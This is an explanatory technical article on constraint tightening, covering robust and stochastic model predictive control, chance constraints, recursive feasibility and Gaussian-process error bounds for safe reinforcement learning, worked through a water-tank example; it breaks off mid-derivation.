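# Constraint tightening: from robust predictive control to reinforcement learning

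## What a constraint margin is and why learned controllers need one

Constraint tightening is a technique from control engineering for keeping a system within a limit when the model that predicts the system's behaviour is imperfect. The controller plans against a stricter limit than the real one, and the difference between the two is the margin. For example, if the water in a tank must never rise above 10 metres and the predicted level is never wrong by more than 0.5 metres, a plan that keeps the predicted level at or below 9.5 metres will keep the real level at or below 10.

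Subtracting the margin is easy, but choosing its size, here 0.5, is hard. In classical control an engineer sets it, for instance from a physical argument about how fast rain can add to the inflow. Many newer controllers contain parts learned from data, such as a model of the system, a rule for choosing actions or a measure of what counts as unsafe. No data sheet lists the error of such a part, so the designer has to estimate the margin from data as well. The question is how to make that estimate, and how much of the original guarantee still holds when the margin itself is uncertain.

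### Planning with a model and learning by trial

In control theory, a system's state is the list of quantities that describe it at one moment, such as a drone's position and speed. An action is whatever the controller can set, such as the thrust of the motors, and a policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. The dynamics are the rule that turns the current state and action into the next state. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write them as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where x is the state, u the action, w random noise and k the time step. They divide f into a part that the designer knows beforehand and a part that has to come from data. The weight of a parcel that a delivery drone has just picked up would belong to the second part. A planning model contains the parts of f that the designer has written down or learned, and the disturbance is the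 part of the motion that this model does not predict.

Chemical plants and oil refineries have used model predictive control since the 1980s. From the current state, the controller uses its planning model to predict where different sequences of actions would lead over a fixed number of future steps, called the horizon. It selects the sequence that best meets its objective while respecting every constraint, applies only the first action, then measures the new state and plans again. Replanning corrects errors only after they occur, which is too late for a strict limit. If the model predicted that a tank's level would stay just under the limit at 9.9 metres and it reaches 10.2, the tank has already overflowed. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describe the most common version as one with a deterministic model, which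 ignores uncertainty. Robust predictive control accounts for uncertainty by planning for every disturbance within a stated bound, often with a tube, a set around the planned path that contains every path the disturbances allow. Stochastic predictive control uses a probability distribution over disturbances, usually with chance constraints, which are limits that the system may break with at most a stated probability.

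Reinforcement learning does not need the planning step. The policy is an explicit function, now usually a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters in response to the rewards that follow the policy's actions. Early in training those actions are close to random, so a learner may find out that an action is unsafe by taking it. Reiter and colleagues see the strengths of the two approaches as nearly complementary. Predictive control suits systems with scarce data and a tractable model, and it can guarantee that its constraints hold for that model. Reinforcement learning suits settings with plentiful data, but it struggles with safety.

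The usual way to put a limit into reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a budget d. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding the policy π that maximises J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(t)] subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(t)] ≤ d. Here r(t) and c(t) are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over all randomness, and the discount factor γ ≤ 1 gives later steps less weight.

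A budget of this kind is weaker than the limit on the tank because it restricts only an average over whole episodes. A policy that incurs a cost of 50 in half its episodes and 0 in the rest meets a budget of 25. Brunke and colleagues put such budgets on the lowest of three levels of safety, below limits that hold with a stated probability and limits that hold at every step without exception. Tightening works on all three levels. For a budget of 25, the designer might train against 22 so that the real average stays under 25.

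### Why the best plan sits at the limit

A limit affects the best plan only if exceeding it would be profitable. If a fuller tank earns more money, the best plan under a limit of 10 fills the tank to exactly 10, because stopping at 9.8 would earn less. Many algorithms for constrained Markov decision processes also drive the policy towards its limit. As Kushwaha and colleagues explain, they raise a penalty on cost while the policy exceeds its budget and lower the penalty when there is slack, which pushes the policy back up towards the budget. At the limit, an error of 0.01 in the wrong direction causes a violation, and if errors are equally likely in either direction, that happens about half the time.

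Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2002), in *Robust optimization*, measured how badly small data errors can make an optimal solution violate its constraints. They solved 90 linear programs (optimisation problems with linear objectives and constraints) from NETLIB, a public library of mostly real-world problems, then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by 0.01%. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original optimal solution then broke some constraint by more than 50% of that constraint's stated value. They also computed solutions that allowed for errors of 0.1% in the coefficients, and these never gave up more than 1% of the objective. All these solutions were fixed in advance, so a controller that measures and replans at every step should do better. The small loss in the objective is also specific to small errors.

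Learned policies show the same pattern, but the margin reduces their performance more. In *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, Lim and Yoo (2026) trained simulated robots to reach goals under a cost budget of 25, using thousands of simulations in parallel. They tested twelve settings, varying the robot, the number of simulations and the method of estimating cost. Without a margin, the average final cost exceeded the budget in every setting, ranging from 26.3 to 29.9. With a margin, it fell below 25 in nine of the twelve. For one robot and one estimation method, the margin cut the reward from 14.6 to 7.6 with 2,000 simulations, but only from 21.2 to 18.8 with 8,000, because more samples justify a smaller margin. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020), which calls the margins "backoffs", describes the same trade-off. Backoffs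 large enough to secure the constraint reduce performance, and shrinking them increases reward but may allow violations.

### Errors in the dynamics, the policy and the cost

Error in the dynamics model is the case closest to classical control. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives the standard approach for a linear system with estimated matrices Â and B̂. The true motion is x(k+1) = Âx(k) + B̂u(k) + w̃(k), where w̃ = Δ_A x + Δ_B u + w combines the matrix errors Δ_A and Δ_B with the real noise w. Existing methods for bounded disturbances then apply to w̃. But w̃ depends on x and u, so a bound that holds during gentle manoeuvres can fail during more aggressive ones. If the estimated effect of an action is off by 0.1 per unit, an action of size 5 produces an error of 0.5 and an action of size 8 an error of 0.8.

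The policy can introduce errors even when the model is accurate. Solving an optimisation problem at every step takes time, so designers sometimes train a neural network to reproduce the planner's answers quickly, and the network's actions differ slightly from the intended ones. Small errors can matter a lot, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski showed with an antenna made of 40 rings, each with its own weight. The optimal weights held the signal in unwanted directions down to 0.018, where the wanted signal is about 1. When each weight varied at random by up to 0.1%, the unwanted signal rose to between 97 and 536. A design that allowed for such errors had a worse value without them, 0.065, but stayed there when the weights varied. In a linear model, an action that is off by e shifts the next state by B̂e, so the designer can treat this error like a model error and add that amount to the disturbance.

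That account does not cover errors in the cost or constraint function, which can lead the system to do harm even when the predicted path is exactly right, because the limit is in the wrong place. Some methods have to learn the limit. In *TraCeS* (2025), the learner never observes the cost function or the threshold, and receives only labels that mark whole trajectories as acceptable or not. More commonly, the learner observes the cost of each step and has to estimate how much will accumulate later. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared such estimates with true values, obtained by averaging over 1,000 episodes. For two established training algorithms and several simulated environments, the estimates were consistently too low during training.

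Learned cost estimates can be too low because training minimises over noisy values. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is off by 0.5, up or down with equal chance. The lower of the two estimates is 9.5 three times out of four and 10.5 otherwise, so it averages 9.75, even though each estimate is correct on average. The policy takes actions that look safe because their cost is underestimated, and later estimates build on those low values. A margin therefore has to cover the error at the action the optimiser chooses, which tends to be worse than the error at an action picked in advance. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tightens a threshold on a learned cost, and its guarantee holds only if the cost estimate ranks actions by their true risk, up to a bounded error.

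### Random noise and missing data

The disturbance combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) defines in the usual way. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data cannot reduce, given the chosen kind of model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the model, and more data or better modelling can in principle reduce it. For the drone, gusts of wind are aleatoric and the unknown weight of the parcel is epistemic. This classification depends on the model, since a richer model that tracked the wind could predict part of what a simpler one treats as random.

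Unlike the margin for noise, the margin for missing knowledge can shrink as the system runs, and it varies from one action to the next. In *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control* (2026), the region that should contain the system's future output grows with the size of the planned inputs and recent measurements, because finite data leave the model's coefficients uncertain and large inputs magnify that uncertainty. If noise were the only source of uncertainty, the region would be the same size for every plan. A controller with a learned model can therefore reduce its uncertainty by choosing a more cautious action, whereas the margin in the tank example is 0.5 for every action.

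More data reduce uncertainty about a quantity only if the data depend on it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which an unknown quantity has no effect on any of the training data, so a million more samples of the same sort leave it exactly as uncertain as before, but a single observation from elsewhere resolves the uncertainty. Tightened control is prone to the same problem. A controller that always stops at 9.5 metres gathers no data on how the water behaves at 9.9, where an overflow pipe might open, so years of records may not improve the model in the region where an error would matter most.

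### What "with probability at least 1 − δ" means

A bound that comes from data can be wrong because the data were unlucky. Statements about learned margins therefore hold "with probability at least 1 − δ", where the designer chooses a small δ, such as 0.05. The probability refers to the draw of the data. If 100 teams each collected their own measurements of the tank and ran the same procedure with δ = 0.05, on average at least 95 of them would get a valid error bound. The other teams' bounds would be too small. Those teams could not tell this from their own data and might overfill the tank repeatedly. This differs from a chance constraint with a 5% allowance, under which a correct controller may overfill the tank on up to 5% of occasions because of noise.

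Lim and Yoo provide a concrete case. They estimate a policy's average cost from E parallel simulations and need to know how far the estimate might fall below the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

√(2S² ln(2/δ) / E) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(E − 1)),

where S² is the variance across simulations and R the largest value that one simulation can contribute. They add this amount to the estimated cost and require the sum to stay within the budget, which comes to the same thing as lowering the budget. Confidence is cheap in this formula: a δ of 0.005 in place of 0.05 raises the first term by about 27%. Precision is expensive, since halving the first term takes four times as many simulations.

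The probability covers only the error that the formula describes. The formula requires independent simulations and costs with a known maximum. Because the training data also contain states that earlier versions of the policy reached, Lim and Yoo add a second term for that mismatch. Their theorem assumes that this term is large enough, but in the experiments they estimate it with another trained network. The margin does not cover error in the network that predicts future cost. Lim and Yoo estimate cost either by adding up observed costs or by using that network. After tightening, three settings still exceeded the budget of 25, with average costs of 25.8, 26.4 and 26.9, and all three used the network.

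## How robust and stochastic predictive control compute the margin

A small version of the tank problem shows how control engineers calculate a margin. Let x be the water level in metres above its usual height. At each step a pump changes the level by u, and rain and leaks change it by a further amount w, so the next level is

x⁺ = x + u + w.

The level must not exceed 1, and the pump can raise or lower it by at most 1 per step (|u| ≤ 1). The controller cannot predict w, but the designer knows that |w| never exceeds 0.1.

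### Feedback around a nominal plan

The controller plans with a nominal model, z⁺ = z + v, which is the same equation without the disturbance. Here z is the planned level and v is the planned pump action. The error e = x − z is the difference between the real level and the planned one.

If the pump carries out the planned actions whatever the level does, disturbances accumulate and the possible error grows by 0.1 a step. The plan would have to bring the level down to 0 by the tenth step and to −1 by the twentieth. That is too pessimistic, because the real controller will see the level rise and respond. The designer therefore builds a simple response into the prediction, in which the pump removes half of any error:

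u = v − 0.5(x − z).

Substituting this into the two equations cancels v and leaves e⁺ = 0.5e + w. The error depends only on past disturbances, not on the plan, so the designer can calculate its largest possible size before the system starts. That size is 0.1 after one step, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.15 after two, and so on.

| Steps ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error without feedback | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
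| Largest error with feedback | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.175 | 0.194 | 0.200 |
| Largest correction by the pump | 0.050 | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

The growth stops at 0.2, since 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2. An error between −0.2 and 0.2 stays in that interval under every allowed disturbance. Control theorists call such a set robust positively invariant.

Systems with several states follow the same steps with matrices. The real system is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, the correction is u = v + K(x − z) with gain matrix K, and the error e = x − z obeys e⁺ = (A + BK)e + w. If W is the set of possible disturbances, the set of possible errors after k steps is the sum W + (A + BK)W + … + (A + BK)ᵏ⁻¹W. Adding two sets means adding every element of one to every element of the other. Chisci, Falugi and Zappa (2002), in *Receding-Horizon Control of Constrained Uncertain Linear Systems with Disturbances*, proved that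 these sets converge when the feedback is stabilising and W is bounded. The limit is the smallest set that contains every error the disturbances can cause from a zero start.

An infinite sum of sets is hard to compute, so designers stop after N terms and add a small allowance for the rest. *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025) gives a formula for that allowance. In the tank example, the first five terms sum to 0.19375 and the allowance is 0.00625, which add up to the full 0.2.

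The more slowly the feedback shrinks errors, the more the margin exceeds the one-step disturbance. The tank's feedback halves errors at each step, so the margin is twice the disturbance bound. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies the same recursion to a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, where errors are multiplied by 0.815 at each step, and the margin would settle at about 5.4 times its one-step value.

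### Subtracting the error set from the limits

Since the real level is z + e and e can be as large as 0.2, the plan must keep z ≤ 0.8. The pump's correction can use up to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of its range, so the planned action must satisfy |v| ≤ 0.9. If the designer tightens only the limit on the level, the pump may already be at full power when a correction is needed.

The general form of this subtraction is the Pontryagin difference. For a set of allowed states X and an error set E, X ⊖ E contains every point z for which z + e lies in X for all e in E. When the limits are linear inequalities, the designer finds the largest amount by which an error in E can raise the left-hand side of each inequality and subtracts it from the right-hand side. For a limit x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and errors of up to 0.2 in each component, the margin is 0.4 if both errors can reach 0.2 at once and less if they can't.

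These margins can take up much of the allowed range. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, considered a system with a position limit of 1.85, a velocity limit of 2 and an input limit of 2.4, under disturbances of up to 0.5 in each state. They chose the feedback by an optimisation that trades off how much of the state limits and how much of the input limit the margins take up. With the feedback they report, the position and velocity limits tighten to about 0.93 and 1.0, half their original values, and the corrections reserve about 0.88 of the 2.4 input limit.

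In the tank, a gain of 1 would be better than 0.5 because it cancels each error in one step. This cuts the error bound to 0.1 and still uses only 0.1 of the pump's range. A system with more states than inputs generally doesn't allow this, because one action cannot cancel every component of the error at once. The rest of this section keeps the gain at 0.5.

### A growing margin or a fixed tube

Two papers established the main ways of using these error sets. Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, observed that constraints and disturbances together can leave a predictive controller with no feasible plan. They proposed tightening the constraints by a margin that grows along the plan. Each plan starts from the measured level, where the error is zero, so the tank's planned level must stay at or below 0.9 one step ahead, 0.85 two steps ahead and 0.825 three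 steps ahead. The pump's limit starts at its full value of 1 and falls to 0.95, then 0.925.

*Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances* (Mayne, Seron and Raković, 2005) uses the limiting error set at every step, so the limits stay at 0.8 and 0.9. If the measured level is 0.95, a plan that starts there breaks its own limit immediately. The method therefore lets the plan start at any nominal level z within 0.2 of the measured level, and the pump applies the planned action plus the correction for the initial gap.

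For the tank, the two schemes often allow the same action. Suppose the measured level is 1. Under the growing margin, the next planned level must be at most 0.9, so the pump must lower the level by at least 0.1. Under the fixed tube, the plan must start at 0.8 and may stay there, and the correction for the gap of 0.2 between the measured and planned levels lowers the level by 0.1.

Zanon and Gros (2021), in *On the Similarity Between Two Popular Tube MPC Formulations*, proved that every plan allowed by the fixed tube corresponds to one allowed by the growing margin, but that the growing margin can also allow plans with no counterpart in the fixed tube. The fixed margin has to cover an error that starts anywhere in the tube, whereas the growing margin starts from the state the controller has just measured. In their two-state example, with inputs limited to 1 and a horizon of 4, the growing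 margin allowed a first action of −1 from a state where the fixed tube ruled it out. They note that the two controllers choose the same action in most cases.

Mayne, Seron and Raković proved a stronger stability result for the fixed tube. They showed that the state approaches the error set around the target exponentially fast, while the 2001 paper proved only that it gets there eventually. Zanon and Gros closed most of that gap by constructing a Lyapunov function for the growing-margin scheme, a quantity that falls along every trajectory until the state reaches the error set. The remaining difference is mostly practical. The fixed tube needs the limiting error set or an outer approximation of it, while the growing margin needs a separate number for each constraint at each step. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024) describes newer versions that avoid most of the set calculations, which scale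 badly with the number of states, by representing the margins implicitly. It also covers elastic tubes, whose cross-section can change along the plan.

### Why a feasible plan now guarantees one later

A controller that replans at every step needs a feasible plan each time. Recursive feasibility means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step, for every disturbance in the allowed set. Without it, a controller could respect its limits for an hour and then reach a state from which no feasible plan exists.

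The proof constructs the next plan from the present one. With a horizon of three steps, for example, a plan exactly at its limits has levels of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825. If the pump carries out the first action and the disturbance takes its worst value, +0.1, the real level is 1.0. The controller keeps the remaining planned actions and adds the feedback correction to each. The deviation of 0.1 then shrinks to 0.05 after one more step and 0.025 after two, so the remaining planned levels rise from 0.85 and 0.825 to 0.9 and 0.85. These are exactly the limits one and two steps ahead in the new problem. The margin grows with each step by just enough to absorb one new disturbance.

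The later inputs need tightening because the corrections also need room in the pump's range. *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a design in which the first action needs no tightening, because the error at a freshly measured state is zero, but tightening the later actions keeps the shifted plan feasible.

The shifted plan is missing its final action. The old plan must end in a terminal set, which is a set of states from which a simple fixed controller can continue indefinitely within the limits, so one action of that controller completes the new plan. In the fixed-tube version of the tank, the controller is v = −0.5z. It stays within the pump's tightened limit of 0.9 as long as |z| ≤ 1.8, and it halves the level at each step, so the terminal set runs from −1.8 to 0.8. The terminal set also rules out plans that are safe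 only within the horizon, such as a car's three-second plan that respects every limit while the car speeds towards a wall four seconds away.

Chisci, Falugi and Zappa compared this condition with a looser one, which requires only that the next state stay in a set from which some safe action always exists. Under the looser condition, the controller can start from more states and still keep within every limit. But the state is not guaranteed to converge, and they give an example in which the system cycles instead.

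### Margins for noise with a known distribution

Worst-case margins assume that every disturbance can take its largest value in the same direction, which may be extremely unlikely. An occasional violation is also acceptable in some applications, such as meeting demand from a warehouse or keeping concentrations in a chemical reactor within bounds (Lorenzen, Dabbene and colleagues, 2015, *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*). A chance constraint usually applies to each step separately. For the tank, it might require at least a 95% chance that the level is at most 1 at each step, which is weaker than requiring a 95% chance that the level stays at or below 1 for the whole run.

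Suppose that w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, and that disturbances at different steps are independent. The feedback still gives e⁺ = 0.5e + w, but we now add the variances of the disturbances' contributions to the error instead of their worst-case values. The long-run variance of the error is 0.05² × (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + …) = 0.00333, so its standard deviation is 0.0577. A Gaussian variable stays below 1.645 standard deviations above its mean 95% of the time, which gives a margin of 1.645 × 0.0577 ≈ 0.095. The plan may go up to 0.905, compared with 0.8 in the worst-case design.

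Lorenzen and colleagues proved that this kind of margin is exact for the predicted state. The chance constraint holds at a given prediction step if and only if the nominal plan respects the limit minus the corresponding quantile of the error. The 95% quantile, for example, is the value that the error stays below with 95% probability. Because the error does not depend on the plan, the designer can compute each quantile once, before the controller runs.

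The margin is sensitive to what the designer assumes about the noise. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise* (Ao, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) covers a wide class of distributions, including ones that change over time, whose tails shrink at least as fast as those of a Gaussian with a stated scale. If the designer knows only the mean and variance, the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality still gives a margin. For the tank with its feedback, the textbook versions of these bounds give the following values.

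| What the designer knows about w | Margin on the level | Protection at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.05 | 0.095 | 95% |
| Sub-Gaussian, scale 0.05 | 0.141 | 95% |
| Mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 only | 0.252 | 95% |
| Never beyond ±0.1 | 0.200 | 100% |

When only a variance is known, the 95% margin is larger than the margin that gives complete protection when a hard bound exists. Capone, Brüdigam and Hirche (2023) criticise the Chebyshev approach for this reason in *Online Constraint Tightening in Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, and instead adjust the margins from observed violations. They also point out that the established methods need an exact description of both the system and its noise.

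### When the guarantee of a next plan fails

Chance constraints make recursive feasibility harder to prove. Lorenzen and colleagues explain that the probability of a violation at a given future time changes as that time approaches, because some of the disturbances have already occurred. A plan that met its 95% limits at one step can therefore fail to meet them at the next, even if the controller follows it exactly.

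The tank's pump is strong enough that this problem doesn't appear, so suppose that it could move the level by only 0.1 per step. The Gaussian margin one step ahead is 0.082, so the planned level can be as high as 0.918. If w is then 0.15, the level is 1.068, and full pumping brings the next planned level down only to 0.968, so no plan meets the limit of 0.918. When the planned level is at its limit, any disturbance above 0.1 leaves no plan that meets the limit, and such disturbances occur about 2.3% of the time.

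When the noise is bounded, designers can restore the guarantee by assuming worst-case disturbances for all but one of the steps before each predicted moment and using the probability distribution only for the remaining one. This gives up most of the advantage of the stochastic approach. If w is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1, the ordinary 95% margin for the tank is about 0.11, the margin with this fix is 0.19 and the worst-case margin is 0.2. As a compromise, Lorenzen and colleagues keep margins close to the ordinary ones but constrain the first step so that the next state always allows some plan. A design parameter sets how often the old plan itself may become unusable. Low values favour fast convergence, while high values let the controller start from more states.

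Even this compromise is unavailable for Gaussian noise, which has no largest value. With any finite margin, each step carries some probability of a larger error, and in an endless run one will occur with probability 1. A worst-case margin would have to be infinite, which leaves no allowed states. Some designers assume the distribution is cut off at a chosen point, but the system will eventually violate that assumption. A cut-off at four standard deviations, or 0.2 for the tank, doubles the worst-case margin to 0.4. Independent Gaussian disturbances would still exceed the cut-off about once in 16,000 steps, or every 26 minutes for a controller that runs ten times a second.

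Methods for unbounded noise need a rule for when the measured state allows no plan. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems using Probabilistic Reachable Sets*, Hewing and Zeilinger (2018) start the plan from the measured state whenever they can, and otherwise from the state that the previous plan predicted, which always allows a solution. They prove that the real system then meets its chance constraints if the noise distribution has a single central peak and the error set is symmetric.

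That proof matters because a constraint can hold in every prediction and still fail in operation. Hewing and Zeilinger simulated an earlier scheme 500 times on a system with a velocity limit. The scheme guaranteed that its predicted velocities would respect the lower limit with probability 80%, but the actual rate over the first ten steps was 76.6%. Their own controller respected the limits in both directions together at a rate of 74.9%, above the required 60%. It needed a large margin, 0.95 on a velocity limit of 1.2, which restricted planned velocities to at most 0.25 in either direction.

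*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018) removes the switching. It applies the tightened constraints only to a nominal state that starts from the initial measurement and is never corrected afterward, so later noise cannot make them infeasible. New measurements affect only the objective. *Predictive control for nonlinear stochastic systems* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2024) extends this idea to nonlinear systems with unbounded noise, using a known model and a known bound on the noise covariance.

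Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object to both strategies. They argue that the probability of avoiding a flat tyre, calculated before a journey, is useless to a driver who already has a puncture, and that planning from a fictitious state amounts to driving on as if the tyre were sound. They also find it inconsistent that these methods would reject a state as infeasible at the start of a run but accept the same state later. Their controller always plans from the measured state and, if necessary, enlarges the constraints by the smallest factor that makes a plan possible. The need for this enlargement disappears over time in expectation.

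The dispute is largely about which probability the designer wants. The schemes with a fictitious state guarantee a probability over all runs from a given starting point. The relaxation scheme guarantees a probability conditional on the current state, and has to loosen the limit when that state is bad. The first guarantee may be more useful for deciding whether to install the controller, but an operator watching the tank overflow needs the second.

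### What the calculation takes as given

Every number in the tank example follows from the designer's inputs, the most important of which is the disturbance set, or the noise distribution in the stochastic version. If |w| can actually reach 0.12, the error can reach 0.24, and the level can reach 1.04 under a plan at 0.8. With the feedback controller running, the mistake will not show until a run of bad disturbances occurs.

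The margin also depends on the model's structure. The error equation is independent of the plan because the system is linear and both equations use the same A and B. According to a published review of the 2005 tube paper, the paper's results depend on linearity and do not extend easily to nonlinear systems. Errors in the matrices can also require a larger margin. If the pump might be 10% stronger than the model assumes, the extra effect can be as large as 0.1, which doubles the largest total disturbance to 0.2. The tightened limits then fall from 0.8 to 0.6 for the level and from 0.9 to 0.8 for the pump. The method of Chisci, Falugi and Zappa handles uncertain matrices directly, but the designer must list a set of extreme models and know that the true one always lies between them.

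The terminal set and its controller come from the same model. In the tank they take two lines of algebra, but a designer whose model is still being learned cannot verify a safe set this way. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore explicitly assume that they are given a backup controller and a region from which that controller never breaks the constraints. For a self-driving car, they suggest a simple linear controller that keeps the car stable in a small region at the centre of its lane, where the system can collect its first data while its model is still poor.

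## Error bounds computed from data with Gaussian processes

In the tank example the designer supplied the range of the disturbance, ±0.1 metres. When nobody knows that range, the designer can estimate it from the tank's own records. Suppose the planning model misses an effect that depends on the level, such as a leak through a crack. The real motion is then

x⁺ = x + u + f(x) + ε,

where f is an unknown function and ε is random noise. After each step the controller knows the old level, the pump action and the new level, so it can compute y = x⁺ − x − u, which is f(x) plus noise. A regression method turns these measurements into a prediction μ(x) and an error bound, and the interval around μ(x) replaces the fixed range for f. The noise ε still needs its own allowance.

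*Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) applies such error bounds to a simulated mass on a spring with an unknown friction-like force. An existing robust predictive controller needed a disturbance set for every state, and the only prior knowledge was that the force lay between −7 and 7. The paper replaces that range with an interval learned from 100 noisy measurements and leaves the controller unchanged. The controller's guarantees still hold with probability at least 1 − δ, because their proofs require only that the true disturbance lies in the set. The bound must be uniform, meaning that it holds at all states at once with that probability, because the controller may visit any state.

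### Gaussian-process regression

Gaussian-process regression starts from a kernel k(x, x′), which states how strongly the values of f at two inputs are related. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−(x − x′)²/2ℓ²), which is 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 once they are several length-scales ℓ apart. The method treats the values of f as jointly Gaussian with mean 0 and covariance k, then conditions on the data. After t measurements, the prediction (the posterior mean) and its variance are

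μ(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y and σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x).

Here y lists the measurements, K holds the kernel values between every pair of measured inputs, and k_t(x) holds those between x and each measured input. The regularisation λ > 0 controls how closely the prediction fits the measurements, and designers often set it to the noise variance. The posterior standard deviation σ(x) is the square root of the posterior variance.

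For the tank, let f be in centimetres per step, let ℓ be 1 metre, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, so λ = 0.01. The controller has one measurement, taken at the usual height, x = 0. At a level 0.46 metres away, the kernel value is 0.9 and

σ = √(1 − 0.9²/1.01) ≈ 0.445.

At the measured level σ is 0.0995, and four metres away it is almost exactly 1, as if there were no data. The formula for σ does not include the measured value y, so a surprising reading changes the prediction but not the stated uncertainty.

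Only nearby data reduce σ by much. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2021) uses the number of measurements within a given distance of a point to bound the variance there. In the tank, a million more measurements at x = 0 would lower σ only from 0.445 to 0.436 at the level 0.46 metres away.

### The scaling factor and its inputs

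To get an error bound, designers multiply σ by a scaling factor β:

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) for every x and after every measurement, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved that this holds with

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

The noise must be sub-Gaussian with scale R, the noise level. The maximum information gain γ is the most information about f that the given number of measurements could provide with the best choice of inputs. The result requires λ slightly above 1, so it does not apply directly to the tank example, where λ is 0.01.

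B is an upper bound on the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). A function in this space is a sum of bumps with the kernel's shape, or a limit of such sums. Its norm grows with the height of the bumps and with how sharply neighbouring bumps oppose each other. If k(x, x) = 1, a single bump of height 2 has norm 2. In that case, B = 2 implies that f stays between −2 and 2 and changes by at most 2 × √(2 − 2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.89 between two levels whose kernel value is 0.9.

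The information gain is often hard to compute, and upper limits on it make β larger. A result from Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis avoids it by using the data that the controller actually has. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the computable form, which with the square root in its correct place is

β = B + (R/√λ) √(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ) / δ)).

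The determinant grows as measurements accumulate, and it grows faster when they are spread out. For the tank's single measurement it is 1 + 1/0.01 = 101. With δ = 0.01, B = 2 and R = 0.1,

β = 2 + √(2 ln(100 × √101)) ≈ 5.7.

At the level 0.46 metres away, the margin is 5.7 × 0.445 ≈ 2.5 cm. Control papers often set β to a constant such as 2, which would give 0.9 cm, but the theory doesn't support that value. The formula for β is easy to get wrong. The displayed version in the 2024 paper omits the square root over the determinant, though the next line includes it. Using the displayed version gives β ≈ 6.3. The 2021 theorem by Fiedler and colleagues omits the factor 1/√λ. Without that factor, β falls to 2.3 and the bound at the measured level falls to 0.23 cm. If f were 0 there, Gaussian noise alone would break that bound about 2% of the time, twice the permitted rate.

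A margin of 2.5 cm is also larger than the 2 cm limit on |f| that B = 2 gives without any data. The bound is useful at the measured level, where it is 0.57 cm, and becomes useful elsewhere as measurements cover more of the range.

B is the hardest input to supply because it depends on the whole unknown function, and no finite set of measurements determines it. *Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) describes finding a reliable bound on the RKHS norm that is not too conservative as an open problem, and *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) studies how to estimate the norm from samples. The error bound also assumes that the designer knows the kernel and its length-scale, but designers usually fit both to the same data.

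### Why the bound survives self-chosen data

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the measurement points were fixed in advance, but a controller's measurement points depend on its earlier readings. If the pump keeps the level away from regions where the leak once looked large, later readings may never correct an unlucky one there.

The proof splits the error μ(x) − f(x) into two parts. The first is at most Bσ(x) and would remain even with noiseless measurements, because the data are sparse and the regularisation pulls the prediction towards 0. The second comes from noise and is at most σ(x)/√λ times a number N. Since N does not depend on x, a single limit on N covers every x. N measures the accumulated noise relative to the amount of data in each direction of the function space, so the result is called a self-normalised bound.

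To limit N, imagine a gambler who bets on the noise. Before each measurement the gambler sees the chosen input xₛ and stakes an amount g(xₛ), and then the noise εₛ arrives. After t bets the gambler's wealth is

exp(Σ g(xₛ)εₛ/R − ½ Σ g(xₛ)²).

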